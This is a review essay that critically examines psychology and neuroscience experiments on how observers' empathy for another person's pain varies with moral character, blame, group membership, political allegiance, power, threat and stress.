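Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Face beauty or soul beauty?*, had 84 students in China read a story about each of eight actors. One story described a volunteer who distributed supplies during an epidemic, and another described someone who bullied and blackmailed roommates. The students then watched short videos in which the actors had everyday accidents, such as cutting a finger, or did the same task without getting hurt. They rated how much pain they thought the actor felt and how much discomfort they felt themselves, both from 1 to 7.

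| Rating | Actor's character | Painful video | Harmless video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's pain | Moral | 5.13 | 1.86 | 3.27 |
| Actor's pain | Immoral | 4.75 | 1.64 | 3.11 |
| Observer's discomfort | Moral | 4.27 | 1.89 | 2.38 |
| Observer's discomfort | Immoral | 2.48 | 1.73 | 0.75 |

Moral character changed estimated pain by 0.16 points and discomfort by 1.63 points, about ten times as much. The students recognised the bully's pain almost as fully as the volunteer's but minded it much less. The brain studies of unfair and immoral people lacked direct reports like these. However, discomfort can be personal distress, so the ratings do not measure empathic concern. Students also saw a summary of the actor's story before every video, so they could easily guess the purpose of the experiment, and some may have been reluctant to admit that a blackmailer's pain upset them.

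Character probably had little effect on the estimates because the videos showed obviously painful events, such as a knife slipping into a finger. De Ruddere and colleagues' volunteers saw only a face and could not see the cause of the pain, which was inside the shoulder.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the actors' attractiveness. In a first experiment, with 26 students and no moral stories, attractive actors received higher pain ratings than less attractive ones (4.72 versus 4.38). When the stories were added, attractiveness made a difference only for immoral characters, whose pain students rated at 4.83 if they were attractive and 4.67 if they were not. This difference of 0.16 points on a seven-point scale is tiny, and it may not be due to looks. Although the researchers could pair any actor with any story, each actor's looks were fixed, and with only four actors in each group, the attractive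 ones may have been better at acting pain.

Physicians have shown the opposite pattern. *Facial Expression Overrides Lumbopelvic Kinematics for Clinical Judgements* cites an experiment by Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues in which physicians gave attractive patients lower ratings for pain, distress and need for help. De Ruddere and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because unattractive people may look less healthy. How healthy someone looks is a useful clue when the cause of their pain is hidden, but irrelevant when the observer has just seen the accident.

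### Blame for the sufferer's condition

The psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory links sympathy for a person to the perceived cause of their misfortune. Observers feel sympathy and are more willing to help if they think the cause was beyond the person's control. If they think the person could have controlled it, they hold the person responsible, feel angry and are less willing to help.

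Blame can have only a small effect on sympathy. In *COVID-19 related stigma and health-protective behaviours among adolescents in the Netherlands*, one group read about people who could have avoided infection and another about people who had little control over it. Blame evidently raised anger more than it reduced sympathy. On a five-point scale, anger averaged 2.34 in the first group and 1.86 in the second, while sympathy averaged 3.72 and 3.92.

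Decety, Echols and Correll studied blame and empathy for pain in *The blame game* (2010). Participants in a brain scanner watched videos of people in pain who were supposedly healthy, had contracted AIDS from a blood transfusion, or had contracted it by injecting drugs. Participants gave higher pain and empathy ratings to the transfusion patients than to the other two groups. Their anterior insula and part of their cingulate cortex also responded more strongly to the transfusion patients. The same part of the cingulate responded less to the drug users than to the healthy people.

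Only some participants discounted the drug users' pain. The more they blamed drug users for having AIDS, the less pain they attributed to them compared with healthy people, even after the researchers adjusted for general prejudice about AIDS. But the adjustment did not cover prejudice against drug users in particular, and people who blame them more probably also dislike them more. Blame for an infection is a poor reason to think that a different pain hurts less, although participants might have assumed that drugs dull pain. Decety and colleagues also concluded that attitudes affect empathy early in processing, but fMRI is too slow to show this.

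Blame may matter less when the need is great. In *Standing-up against moral violations*, 290 participants rated their willingness to intervene on behalf of a sibling or an acquaintance. In the mildest situations, willingness averaged 5.99 when the person was not responsible for the trouble and 4.67 when they were. In the most severe situations, it averaged above 6 in both cases. Severe pain may reduce the effect of blame in the same way, but the study did not vary how much pain someone was in.

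### Turning against innocent people

Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, proposed that observers sometimes turn against people who suffer through no fault of their own, although attribution theory predicts sympathy for them. In their just-world account, people need to believe that everyone gets what they deserve, because otherwise there would be little point in working for what they want. Seeing an innocent person suffer threatens this belief. Observers can protect it by ending the suffering, compensating the person, or finding something the person did wrong. If none of this is possible, they can decide that the sufferer is a bad person who deserves to suffer.

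Lerner and Simmons showed 72 female students a video of another student receiving painful electric shocks for mistakes in a memory task. The victim was an actor, and the shocks were fake. The observers then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. The researchers subtracted each observer's rating of herself, so a negative score meant she thought less of the victim than of herself. The observers were in six groups that believed different things about the victim.

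| What the observers believed | Average score |
|---|---|
| She would now receive money instead of shocks | −5.1 |
| The video was an old recording, and she was fine | −11.1 |
| The experiment was over | −12.9 |
| They had voted on what would happen next but did not know the result | −25.2 |
| She would receive more shocks | −25.8 |
| She had agreed to the shocks so that they could get course credit | −34.0 |

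In Lerner and Simmons's experiment, observers thought much less of the victim if they expected her to receive more shocks than if they knew she would be paid. Almost everyone who could vote chose to pay her, but voting improved their opinion of her only if they also learned that the vote had succeeded. Lerner and Simmons take this as evidence that observers need to see justice done, and that wanting to help is not enough. Observers rated the victim lowest when she agreed to suffer for their benefit. The researchers argue that this was because her generosity made the suffering even more unjust. But she agreed only after the experimenter pressured her, so some observers may have thought her weak.

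The evidence is weaker for the simplest prediction, that people think less of a victim whose suffering will continue than of one whose suffering has ended. People who expected more shocks rated the victim at −25.8, and people who believed the experiment had just ended rated her at −12.9, but the difference was not statistically reliable. On a second measure, how much other people would like the victim, the ratings of those who expected more shocks differed reliably from the ratings of those who watched an old recording, but not from the ratings of those who believed the experiment had just ended.

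None of the women included in the analysis doubted that the shocks were real, so suspicion that the victim was faking cannot explain why they thought badly of her. In this experiment, her pain changed their impression of her, whereas in De Ruddere and colleagues' experiment, the impression changed the estimate of pain. Outside the laboratory, a link between disliking people and discounting their pain could run in both directions.

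Later experiments suggest that the effect is usually small. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, pooled 55 experiments with 5,947 participants. On average, a more unjust outcome lowered opinions of the victim by 0.15 standard deviations. Older experiments had larger effects, but they also tended to use more vivid material, such as apparently live video instead of written descriptions. Dawtry and colleagues ran two new experiments to separate the effect of vividness from the age of the study, and found that more vivid material did increase derogation. Publication bias is still a problem, because the estimated average falls from 0.15 to 0.04 if journals moderately favour results that show derogation.

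People may also blame victims without appearing to. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (2019) reports that participants rarely blamed innocent victims openly. But when a victim's suffering posed a greater threat to their belief in a just world, they attributed it more to causes that the victim could control. Most participants did not expect others to see such statements as blame. If this is right, the just-world account can explain why observers look for a controllable cause, and attribution theory can explain how they react once they think they have found one.

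Attribution theory predicts sympathy for innocent people whom the observer cannot help, but the just-world account predicts derogation. For people who caused their own suffering, attribution theory predicts anger, while Lerner and Simmons suggest that observers have less need to attack their character because those people's actions already explain what happened to them. The higher ratings for transfusion patients fit attribution theory. They do not refute the just-world account, because participants in that experiment rated pain and empathy, and an observer can pity someone while thinking less of them.

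Observers can also help someone they have derogated. In *Justification and compensation*, 136 women watched a victim receive what looked like painful shocks. Those who saw her suffer gave her more compensation than a control group did, and derogating her first did not change this.

### Doubting that pain is real

Observers often rely on medical evidence to decide whether pain is real. *We discount the pain of others when pain has no medical explanation* (De Ruddere et al., 2012) reports two experiments in which participants watched videos of patients and learned whether there was medical evidence for the pain. When there was none, participants gave lower ratings for the patient's pain and for their own distress, sympathy and inclination to help. A scan or a diagnosis deserves some weight, but the lack of one is weak evidence that someone is pretending, because much of the pain that patients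 report to family doctors has no clear medical explanation.

In a follow-up, *Discounting pain in the absence of medical evidence*, the group attributed this discounting to observers' negative views of the patient. Because observers think less of someone whose pain has no medical explanation, likability and credibility may be hard to separate even when researchers vary only the medical evidence.

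A psychiatric diagnosis could also make pain less credible. In *Does a diagnosis of depression influence observer ratings of pain severity?*, Turcotte and Holtzman (2023) gave 188 students a case history of a woman with persistent shoulder pain after a fall from a ladder. Half the histories mentioned a recent diagnosis of major depression, and the others ruled out mental health problems. All the students then watched the same silent video of her moving her arms.

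The diagnosis made no difference to how much pain the students thought she was in (d = 0.01, or one hundredth of a standard deviation). The students also did not generally underestimate her pain. About 44 percent came within one point of her own average rating of 4.3 out of 10, while 32 percent guessed higher and 24 percent lower.

Turcotte and Holtzman nevertheless report an indirect effect, based on mediation analysis. This method divides the effect of one variable on another into separate paths through intermediate variables. They predicted that the diagnosis would lead students to attribute the pain to psychological causes, which would make it seem less genuine and so lower their estimates. The published figures imply that the diagnosis raised psychological attribution by about 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. Each point of psychological attribution was associated with a fall of 0.15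 points in how genuine the pain seemed, and each point of genuineness with a rise of 0.57 points in estimated pain. The indirect effect is the product:

1.05 × (−0.15) × 0.57 ≈ −0.09.

This is less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.21 to −0.01. The analysis also found a path that raised the estimates by 0.19 points. Among students who thought the pain equally genuine, those who attributed it more to psychological causes estimated more pain. The total indirect effect across all paths was 0.009, so the experiment gives no evidence that, on balance, the diagnosis led students to see less pain.

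Mediation analysis also cannot establish that each step causes the next. Turcotte and Holtzman assigned the diagnosis at random, but they only measured the students' beliefs about the pain. A student who saw little pain in the video may have concluded that it was not genuine, which would reverse the last step. This is a serious possibility because the students estimated the woman's pain before they answered questions about its causes and genuineness. Some students may also be sceptical of pain in general and give low ratings for both pain and genuineness. The experiments on medical evidence test the last step better because they varied a reason for believing the patient, although a medical finding may also suggest a worse injury.

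The diagnosis might have had more effect if the woman's pain had lacked an obvious cause. Turcotte and Holtzman chose an injury so that they could study depression separately from unexplained pain, but a fall from a ladder gave the students a good reason to believe her.

### Clinicians' judgements and treatment

Most observers in these experiments were students or members of the public, and clinicians may judge differently. De Ruddere and colleagues raise the possibility that professionals attribute a patient's unpleasant behaviour to the pain, whereas other people would hold it against the patient.

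Training does not seem to remove the problem altogether. Turcotte and Holtzman cite experiments with written cases in which both professional and informal care providers underestimated the pain of people with psychiatric conditions. They also cite evidence that observers attribute less pain to women who seem untrustworthy and are more likely to think these women exaggerate.

Researchers writing for IASP, the International Association for the Study of Pain, describe an experiment in which they showed pain doctors and medical students in the UK videos of patients whose faces looked more or less trustworthy. Participants estimated the pain, judged whether the patient was exaggerating or minimising it, and rated treatment options. Referral letters also mentioned depression, but the researchers left this out of their analysis because they were not confident that participants had understood whether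 the depression came before or after the pain. Turcotte and Holtzman's experiment has the same ambiguity, since a recent diagnosis of depression could be a consequence of persistent pain.

Asking doctors to rate treatments is more informative than asking only for pain estimates, but they may choose differently for a patient who is in the room and can object. Records of actual care avoid this problem but make it hard to isolate the effect of a doctor's impression of the patient. For example, Turcotte and Holtzman cite research in which women's pain was more likely than men's to be undertreated and to lead to a prescription for psychiatric medication. Doctors may have found the women less credible, but the women may also have had different conditions or asked for different treatment. The same difficulty applies to studies of racial differences in pain care.

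People can also mistake fear of infection for blame. In *I think they are infected because of their ignorance*, a 2025 study of HIV stigma in Kazakhstan's healthcare system, a nurse said that staff would not refuse to treat a patient with HIV but that "the approach will be different". She meant extra precautions against infection, which a nurse might take even with a patient she did not blame.

A biased estimate of pain does not always lead to worse treatment. If a doctor chooses a painkiller based on the diagnosis, a low estimate may not change the prescription. It could matter much more when the diagnosis is uncertain and the doctor has to rely on the patient's account.

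## Group membership, status and political opponents

Observers often respond to a sufferer's group before they know anything about the sufferer's conduct. Suppose a woman leaving a football ground sees a man slip on the steps and twist his ankle. She may wince and stop to help if he is wearing her team's scarf, but walk on if he is wearing the rival team's. Psychologists call her own team's supporters her ingroup, the rival's supporters her outgroup, and the difference between her responses intergroup empathy bias. *Their pain gives us pleasure* (Cikara et al., 2014) includes pleasure at an outgroup member's pain in its definition of the bias.

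The woman might feel more empathy than usual for a fellow fan, or less than usual for a rival. An experimenter can tell which by also measuring her response to a third man who wears no team scarf. If she responds to him as she does to the rival, she is favouring her own side, and if she responds to him as she does to the fellow fan, she is discounting the other side.

Even arbitrary group membership can affect empathy for pain. Montalan, Lelard and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Investigation of the Influence of Social Categorization on Empathy for Pain*, put participants into arbitrary groups and showed them pictures of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations. Participants imagined that the limb was their own, a group member's or an outsider's, and their judgements of pain favoured their own group. In South Africa, *(Not) part of the team* (2023) used two invented teams, each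 with Black and white members. When something painful happened to a team member, participants felt much sorrier for members of their own team than for members of the other (F(1, 58) = 89.97, p < 0.001). The sufferer's race also affected how sorry they felt.

Invented teams have no history of cheating or violence, so the gap in empathy does not depend on a grievance. But each participant in South Africa rated members of both teams, and some may have guessed that the experimenters expected them to take sides.

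### Football fans who could share a shock

Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010) studied real rivals and gave observers a chance to help. According to Big Think's account, they recruited 16 men from a football fan club in Zurich. Each man met a supporter of his own team and a supporter of its main rival, both of whom were students working for the experimenters. When one of them faced a painful shock, the man in the scanner could take half of it himself, watch a football video while the other man received it, or watch the other man suffer.

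Each participant made nine choices, 144 in all. On average, the men offered to share a fellow fan's shock significantly more often than a rival's, though the difference was not huge. They chose to watch someone suffer in only nine of the 144 choices.

*The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* reports that the left anterior insula responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain than to a rival's, and that this activity correlated with willingness to share the pain. A rival's pain produced more activity in the lower part of the right striatum, and men with more activity there were less likely to help the rival.

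The experiment is valuable because it connects a brain response to a painful choice, but 16 people are too few to show how strong the connection is. At that sample size, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.8. The experiment also did not include a man without a scarf for comparison, so the difference in insula activity could come from favouring fellow fans, discounting rivals, or both. The striatum result suggests that the response to a rival was more than a weaker version of the response to a fellow fan, but the men's reluctance to watch is some evidence that they did not much enjoy the rival's pain.

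### How firm the racial effect is

Most research on group membership and empathy for pain concerns race. In an early fMRI experiment, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2009) showed 33 students films of people in pain. The students' anterior cingulate cortex responded more strongly to the pain of people of their own ethnicity than to that of others. Han (2018) reviewed later experiments in *Neurocognitive Basis of Racial Ingroup Bias in Empathy* and found consistent evidence of stronger neural responses to the pain of people of one's own race, in several brain regions and at several points in time.

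The meta-analyses agree only partly on where the effect occurs. Sun and colleagues, whose meta-analysis covered race and other groups, found greater activity for the ingroup in the medial prefrontal cortex and a difference in the insula. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (2021) found the
 medial prefrontal difference but not the one in the insula. The medial prefrontal cortex is active when people think about themselves and others, so a difference there alone could mean that observers think more about ingroup members without sharing more of their pain.

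Both meta-analyses pooled the locations in the brain where studies reported effects. An experiment that finds no difference between groups has no location to include, so this method can show where published effects cluster, but not how large the typical effect is or how many experiments failed to find one. The experiments are also small; three of the race studies in Sun and colleagues' list had 25, 27 and 30 participants.

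The evidence of bias is weaker when observers report their own responses. Čolić (2023), in *Intergroup Empathy*, reviewed the literature and found bias throughout the brain studies but not consistently in behaviour, which includes ratings. Researchers usually explain the mismatch by saying participants hide their racial bias. Čolić tested this explanation with football fans, who have little reason to hide their dislike of a rival. In two experiments modelled on the brain studies, fans looked at painful and neutral faces and rated the person's pain and their own discomfort. The ratings showed no bias, and neither did a third experiment in which fans of either team described everyday accidents. Bias appeared only in a fourth experiment, where the injuries came from football tackles.

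The four experiments had 362 participants, far more than a typical scanning study, so their failure to find the effect in ratings should be taken seriously. The brain findings could still be right, since a brain response can differ without the observer noticing or reporting it. But the experiments make embarrassment a less convincing explanation. The bias in brain activity may be too slight to affect what people feel, or a rival's scarf may affect observers only when the rivalry matters to them.

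Racial bias is better established in judgements of how much pain someone is in. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* pooled 40 experiments by its own research team, with 6,252 participants. Participants saw pain less readily on Black faces than on white ones, and this bias carried over into the treatment they recommended. Black participants showed it too, so it can't be explained simply by people favouring their own group. The bias was stronger in people who dehumanised Black people more or had less contact with them, but these associations were small.

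Many experiments support the finding that brain responses to pain differ by race, although the size of the difference is uncertain. It is much less clear whether observers feel less concern for a sufferer of another race. Observers from any group can also underestimate pain because of stereotypes about the sufferer's group.

### Concern for political opponents

The gap in what people say they feel is much clearer for political opponents. In *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, Casey, Vanman and Barlow (2023) ran four preregistered studies with 4,737 participants in the US and the UK. Each participant read about one person in distress, such as someone with a sprained ankle. In the first study, the person was a 30-year-old assistant manager in a shop, married with a young child. The description also presented the person as the participant's political ally or opponent, or did not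 mention politics. Participants then rated how sympathetic, warm and compassionate they felt, from 0 to 10, as a measure of empathic concern.

The first three studies included a person whose politics participants did not know, who plays the part of the man without a scarf.

| Study and observers | Ally | Politics unknown | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, March 2020: liberals | 6.74 | 6.41 | 4.77 |
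| US, March 2020: conservatives | 6.65 | 6.53 | 5.95 |
| UK, September 2020: liberals | 6.46 | 6.33 | 4.40 |
| UK, September 2020: conservatives | 6.34 | 6.24 | 5.37 |
| US, September 2021: Democrats | 7.10 | 6.70 | 4.27 |
| US, September 2021: Republicans | 7.28 | 6.69 | 4.60 |

In every row, concern falls much further from the unknown person to the opponent than it rises from the unknown person to the ally, so the gap seems to come mainly from reduced concern for opponents. However, participants may have assumed that the unknown person shared their politics, as many of their friends presumably do. If so, the table would understate how much they favour allies.

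Casey and colleagues combined the comparisons between allies and opponents from all four studies, which left 3,759 people. The correlation between empathic concern and whether the person described was an ally or an opponent was 0.44 overall, 0.52 for liberals and 0.36 for conservatives. These correlations correspond to differences between averages of about 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 standard deviations, respectively. The overall difference is large for social psychology. Each participant read about only one person, so nobody could show loyalty by rating an ally above an opponent.

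On the other measures, participants said they were less willing to cheer up or help an opponent than an ally, but their perspective-taking hardly differed. In the first study, liberals' agreement that they could imagine and understand the person's feelings averaged 3.41 for allies and 2.70 for opponents on a scale from −5 to 5, a difference that was not significant. People apparently understood how an opponent with a sprained ankle felt but cared less about it. Even so, they did not want opponents to suffer. Liberals on average disagreed that they would avoid the conservative or that the conservative deserved what happened, though less strongly than for an ally.

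These results seem to conflict with Čolić's, since the injuries in both cases were unrelated to the rivalry (a sprained ankle for political opponents, everyday accidents for football fans). One possible reason for the difference is that people think political opponents do real harm, while rival fans are harmless once the match is over.

### Moral judgement, dislike and perceived harm

Casey and colleagues argue that people feel less concern for political opponents partly because they judge them immoral, not only because they dislike them or find them different. In the first two studies, participants rated whether the person was probably good or had poor moral values, whether they would like the person, and how similar the person was to them. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in concern each judgement explained.

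Moral judgement accounted for part of the gap in concern between political allies and opponents, but liking accounted for more. Among US liberals, concern was 1.97 points lower for opponents than for allies. In the analysis, moral judgement accounted for 0.54 points of this gap and liking for 1.02. Among UK liberals, the gap was 2.06 points, of which moral judgement accounted for 0.46, liking for 0.79 and similarity for 0.40. Moral judgement explained about a quarter of the gap among liberals. The corresponding amounts for conservatives were smaller.

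The later studies tested other explanations in place of liking and similarity, including how much harm participants thought the person's party did. In 2021, Democrats' concern for opponents was 2.83 points lower than their concern for allies, and a path from perceived party harm through moral judgement accounted for 2.23 of those points. The 2.23 figure is probably inflated, because people tend to dislike those they judge immoral, and an analysis that omits liking can attribute its effect to moral judgement. The claim that moral judgement matters beyond liking and similarity therefore depends on the first two studies.

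Even there, liking and moral judgement are not fully separated. Casey and colleagues measured liking with a single statement, which cannot capture everything that makes someone appealing or unappealing. Any dislike it missed could still affect answers about whether the opponent was "probably a good person", and the analysis would count that dislike as moral judgement.

The order of cause and effect is also uncertain. Participants may have felt little concern for an opponent and then justified it by judging the person immoral, much as Lerner and Simmons's observers may have justified a victim's suffering. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that mediation analysis cannot settle this, and suggest manipulating perceived morality or harm directly. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with moral and immoral life stories, and found that bad character reduced observers' discomfort at a stranger's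 pain. So moral judgement probably reduces concern for political opponents, but how much of the effect it explains is unknown.

Perceived harm is a plausible source of that judgement. One participant compared empathy for opponents to trying to "remain civil to someone who just stabbed you." In 2021, supporters of both parties were about equally sure that their own party did no harm. However, Democrats agreed more strongly that Republicans did harm (1.67 on a scale from −3 to 3) than Republicans agreed that Democrats did (1.33). Casey and colleagues point out that unequal perceptions of harm may have a basis in fact. Even a person who is right about the harm a party does might be wrong to hold all of its voters responsible.

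All four studies asked people to imagine how they would feel, and being cold towards an invented opponent has no consequences. Some participants may have used the ratings to express their politics. They would also know more about a real neighbour with a sprained ankle than a party and a job. The studies could therefore exaggerate the gap, but they could also understate it, because real opponents can be rude or threatening and the person in the story was not.

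### Whether liberals and conservatives differ

In an earlier study, Hasson, Tamir and colleagues (2018) asked people in the US, Israel and Germany about protesters injured at a demonstration. Liberals reported more empathy than conservatives for allies, opponents and protesters whose politics they did not know, but both groups reduced their empathy for opponents by the same amount. Casey and colleagues object that the injured people were political protesters, so participants were responding to the protest as well as to the injury.

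This objection may explain the different results, but their own evidence for an asymmetry is also uneven. The correlation was higher for liberals than for conservatives in the first study (0.39 and 0.15) and the second (0.45 and 0.22), nearly equal in the third (0.48 and 0.45), and higher for liberals again in the fourth (0.58 and 0.39). The fourth study was the largest and supplied half of the people in the combined analysis. A larger gap among liberals is therefore likely in samples like these, but it is not a fixed trait of liberals.

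Casey and colleagues suggest that norms within each party shift with events. For example, conservatives may have become more tolerant to distance themselves from the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The dates do not fit this example well, because the asymmetry had already appeared in both studies from 2020 and was weakest in the first study after the attack. The researchers also suggest that conservatives who take online surveys may be unusually moderate. This would shrink the gap among conservatives in the studies, and the result could not be generalised to conservatives as a whole.

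### Power and status

Power is control over what happens to other people, such as their pay or punishment, while status is respect from them. One theory predicts that powerful people respond less to others' pain because they depend less on them and so have less reason to pay attention. The evidence is mixed. *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain* (Ma, Wu and Zhang, 2019) cites studies in which power made people worse at recognising emotions, others in which it made them better, and a meta-analysis with an average correlation of only 0.07.

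Ma and colleagues tested whether power affects empathy for pain in 38 students. Half wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and half about a time when someone had power over them. All the students then rated how much pain was visible in pictures of hands and feet while the researchers recorded ERPs. On a nine-point scale, painful pictures raised the ratings by 4.51 points in the high-power group and 4.43 in the low-power group, a difference of only 0.08 points. Painful pictures also increased the P3, but power did not significantly change this increase or the response to pain in any other ERP wave.

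The researchers claim that power strengthened P1, an early wave associated with visual processing, for both painful and harmless pictures. The difference was marginal (p = 0.06), and they had switched from average to peak amplitude for this wave after seeing the data. Even if the difference were reliable, it would reflect attention to pictures in general rather than empathy for pain.

The experiment is a weak test of the theory. With 19 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The writing task hardly changed how powerful the students felt, with one group rating itself 4.74 and the other 4.03 on a seven-point scale. Even the students who remembered having been in charge had no power over the people in the pictures, unlike a manager who sees an employee get hurt.

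In their last two studies, Casey and colleagues measured how much power people thought their party had. Republicans who thought their party was more powerful reported more concern for Democrats, whereas the theory about powerful people would suggest less. But the effect was small, and power could not explain the difference between the parties. Even the Democrats who thought their party was most powerful reported no more concern for opponents than the Republicans who thought theirs was least powerful.

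### How the gap can change

A few acts of kindness from an outgroup member can increase the brain's response to that group's pain. Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016) tested this with participants in Switzerland in *How learning shapes the empathic brain*. According to Pacific Standard's *Empathy for Outsiders Can Be Taught*, each participant faced pain in 20 trials and was spared in 15 of them by another person's help. Two new people then took part, one Swiss and one from the Balkans, and the participant watched one of them receive painful shocks.

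At first, participants' brains responded less to the pain of an outgroup member than to that of an ingroup member. After an outgroup member had helped them, their brains responded more strongly to the pain of a different member of that group. Simple gratitude is an unlikely explanation, since the person in pain had not helped them. The University of Zurich attributes the change to a learning signal that arises when an experience with a stranger is surprisingly positive. In learning theory, people revise an expectation in proportion to how wrong it was. If this applies here, help should most affect participants who expected the least from the group, and repeated help should have less effect as they come to expect it.

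The effect lasted at least 20 minutes, co-author Jan Engelmann told Neuroscience News, but nobody knew how much longer. The result is a change in brain activity, so it doesn't show that participants cared more about people from the Balkans or would have helped them. In everyday life, people may treat a kind outsider as an exception, which would keep the change from spreading to the rest of the group.

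Changing which group seems relevant can also increase empathy. The review *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes evidence that observers' brain responses to pain in people of another race increase when they share a team with those people or attend to their feelings. The woman at the football ground might respond differently to the rival fan if she noticed that he worked at her hospital.

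A direct appeal for empathy with political opponents may fail if people believe the other side does serious harm. Casey and colleagues think it may work better to weaken the link between the party and the individual, and cite evidence that the gap shrinks when people see more variety among the other party's supporters. A Democrat who learns that many Republicans oppose a policy she thinks is cruel has less reason to blame the next Republican she meets for it.

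## Threat and stress

Social threat is the sense that another person may harm, reject or exploit one. It could weaken empathy in three ways. First, it could lead sufferers to hide their pain, as when a boy jams his finger in a door but keeps a straight face because a school bully is watching. Second, it could reduce an observer's concern for the person who poses the threat, so the boy may not feel sorry for the bully if he jams his own finger the next day. Third, it could put the observer under stress. A new pupil who knows nobody, for example, may be too tense to wince at anyone's injury.

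### Hiding pain from a threatening person

An evolutionary account of pain predicts that people will show less pain to someone who threatens them, even if they feel just as much, because a grimace brings help from a friend but shows an enemy a weakness to exploit. Peeters and Vlaeyen (2011), in *Feeling More Pain, Yet Showing Less*, tested this with 67 participants, who each received five electric shocks from an actor posing as another participant. To vary only the actor's apparent intention, they led some participants to believe that five was the minimum the actor could give, others that it was a fixed number, and others that it was the maximum. As the perceived threat increased, participants' faces showed less pain. The pain they reported increased, specifically among people who tend to dwell on pain and expect the worst from it.

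The gap between report and expression did not appear in the next experiment, a first attempt described in *Hide your Pain* (Karos, Meulders and colleagues, 2020). Seventy-one women received ten shocks from an actor who had either chosen the maximum or followed instructions. The actor's choice affected neither the women's facial expressions nor the intensity of the pain they reported. The researchers suspected that the actor had seemed threatening even when following instructions. They had also compared different groups of women, and some people's faces are much more expressive than others', which could have hidden an effect.

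They therefore designed a second experiment in which each of 32 women received shocks from two actors. The threatening actor could give between 1 and 10 shocks, chose 10, and acted distant and uninterested. The other could give between 10 and 20, also chose 10, and expressed some concern. This time there was a gap between the pain the women reported and the pain their faces showed. With the threatening actor, they rated the pain as slightly more intense (6.18 versus 5.71 out of 10) and more unpleasant (5.46 versus 4.81). Yet their faces showed less than half as much pain, with a score of 3.01 versus 6.97 for movements such as lowering the brow and squeezing the eyes shut.

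The difference in facial expression is large, but the method may have exaggerated it. One of the two actors scored all the videos used in the analysis. She had sat opposite the women during half of their shocks, so she could probably tell which condition each recording came from. Karos scored a fifth of the videos independently and mostly agreed with her, but he had designed the experiment. The same actor always played the threatening role, so some of the difference could be due to her rather than the role.

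It is also unclear whether the threatening actor suppressed the women's expressions or the kind one encouraged them. Karos and colleagues suggest that people may hide pain from strangers by default and show it only to someone who seems actively supportive. This would explain their first result, because neither actor in that experiment offered support. The pain ratings are also ambiguous, because the women gave them aloud in front of the actor and may have given high numbers partly in protest.

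If threat does suppress expression, an observer who judges by the face will see less pain just when the sufferer feels more, even if the observer's capacity for empathy is intact. Karos and colleagues worry about patients with chronic pain, who often feel that others stigmatise or disbelieve them. Such a patient may keep a still face in front of a sceptical doctor, which gives the doctor another reason for doubt. But these experiments measured sufferers' expressions without testing how observers interpreted them, and an observer who also heard the sufferers' pain ratings might correct for the face.

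### Less compassion for the person who chose the shocks

After the shocks, the experimenter told the women in the second experiment that they would swap roles with the actors. Each woman chose how many shocks each actor would receive, from 1 to 20, and rated how she felt when she imagined the actor receiving them. The experiment therefore measured empathy in women who had just been in pain, towards the people who had chosen to cause it. Someone who had only watched might have felt differently.

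The women felt less compassion and less distress for the threatening actor than for the other actor. Compassion, which corresponds to empathic concern, averaged 19.84 out of 30 for the threatening actor and 25.40 for the other. Distress averaged 14.99 out of 40 for the threatening actor and 18.16 for the other. As a share of each scale, compassion was 19 percentage points lower and distress 8 points lower, so concern seems to have fallen more than distress, although Karos and colleagues do not report a test of that difference.

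The women still felt compassion for the threatening actor, who received about two thirds of the maximum compassion score. But they assigned her more than twice as many shocks as they assigned the kinder actor (8.45 versus 3.84). Nine of the 31 women whose choices the researchers recorded gave the threatening actor more than the ten shocks they had received themselves, while none did this to the kinder actor.

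Threat may not be the main reason the women felt less empathy for the actor. When they rated their feelings, they no longer expected shocks from her, but they still knew about her past conduct, which resembled that of the unfair player in Singer and colleagues' trust game. The questionnaire that measured social threat also asked how close the women felt to the actor and whether she seemed honest, so a high score could reflect dislike as well as fear. The "Killer" label had a similar problem because it implied both danger and immorality. In the first experiment, women who felt more threatened also reported less empathy, but dislike of the actor could explain both.

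An experimenter could separate fear from resentment by comparing two actors. The rules force one to give the maximum shock, with more shocks to come, so that actor is still dangerous but has done nothing cruel. The other chose to give the maximum but has finished, and no longer poses a danger despite having been cruel.

### Stress between strangers

A stranger can be stressful without doing anything unkind. Martin and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Reducing Social Stress Elicits Emotional Contagion of Pain* that this stress prevents emotional contagion, and tested the idea in mice and students.

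The mouse experiments use an injection of dilute acetic acid, which causes abdominal cramps and writhing. Two injected cagemates writhe more together than each would alone, but two injected strangers do not. Cho, Deol and Martin (2021), in *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research*, describe two earlier findings that suggest this is contagion. An opaque barrier between the cagemates removed the effect, so it seems to depend on seeing the other mouse. Also, mice given an irritant in the paw licked it more beside a partner given a stronger dose and less beside a partner given a weaker one. Excitement from having company could explain an increase in licking but not a decrease.

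Martin and colleagues then gave strangers metyrapone, a drug that blocks the production of glucocorticoids, the group of stress hormones that includes cortisol. The strangers now writhed more when together, as cagemates do.

In the human version, students held a hand in ice-cold water for 30 seconds and rated the pain. One student in each pair did this alone, then both did it together, and then the other did it alone. The researchers subtracted each student's rating when alone from their rating when together, which removes differences in how well people tolerate cold. The order also tends to cancel out any effect of repeating the immersion. If the second immersion hurts more than the first, the score rises for the student who began alone and falls for the student who began with a partner.

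Friends reported more pain together than alone, while strangers reported about the same. Other pairs of strangers took either 750 milligrams of metyrapone or a placebo an hour beforehand, and those who took the drug reported more pain. The placebo controls for what people expect a pill to do. Subtracting the ratings students gave alone helps account for the possibility that metyrapone simply makes cold water more painful, because that would raise those ratings as well.

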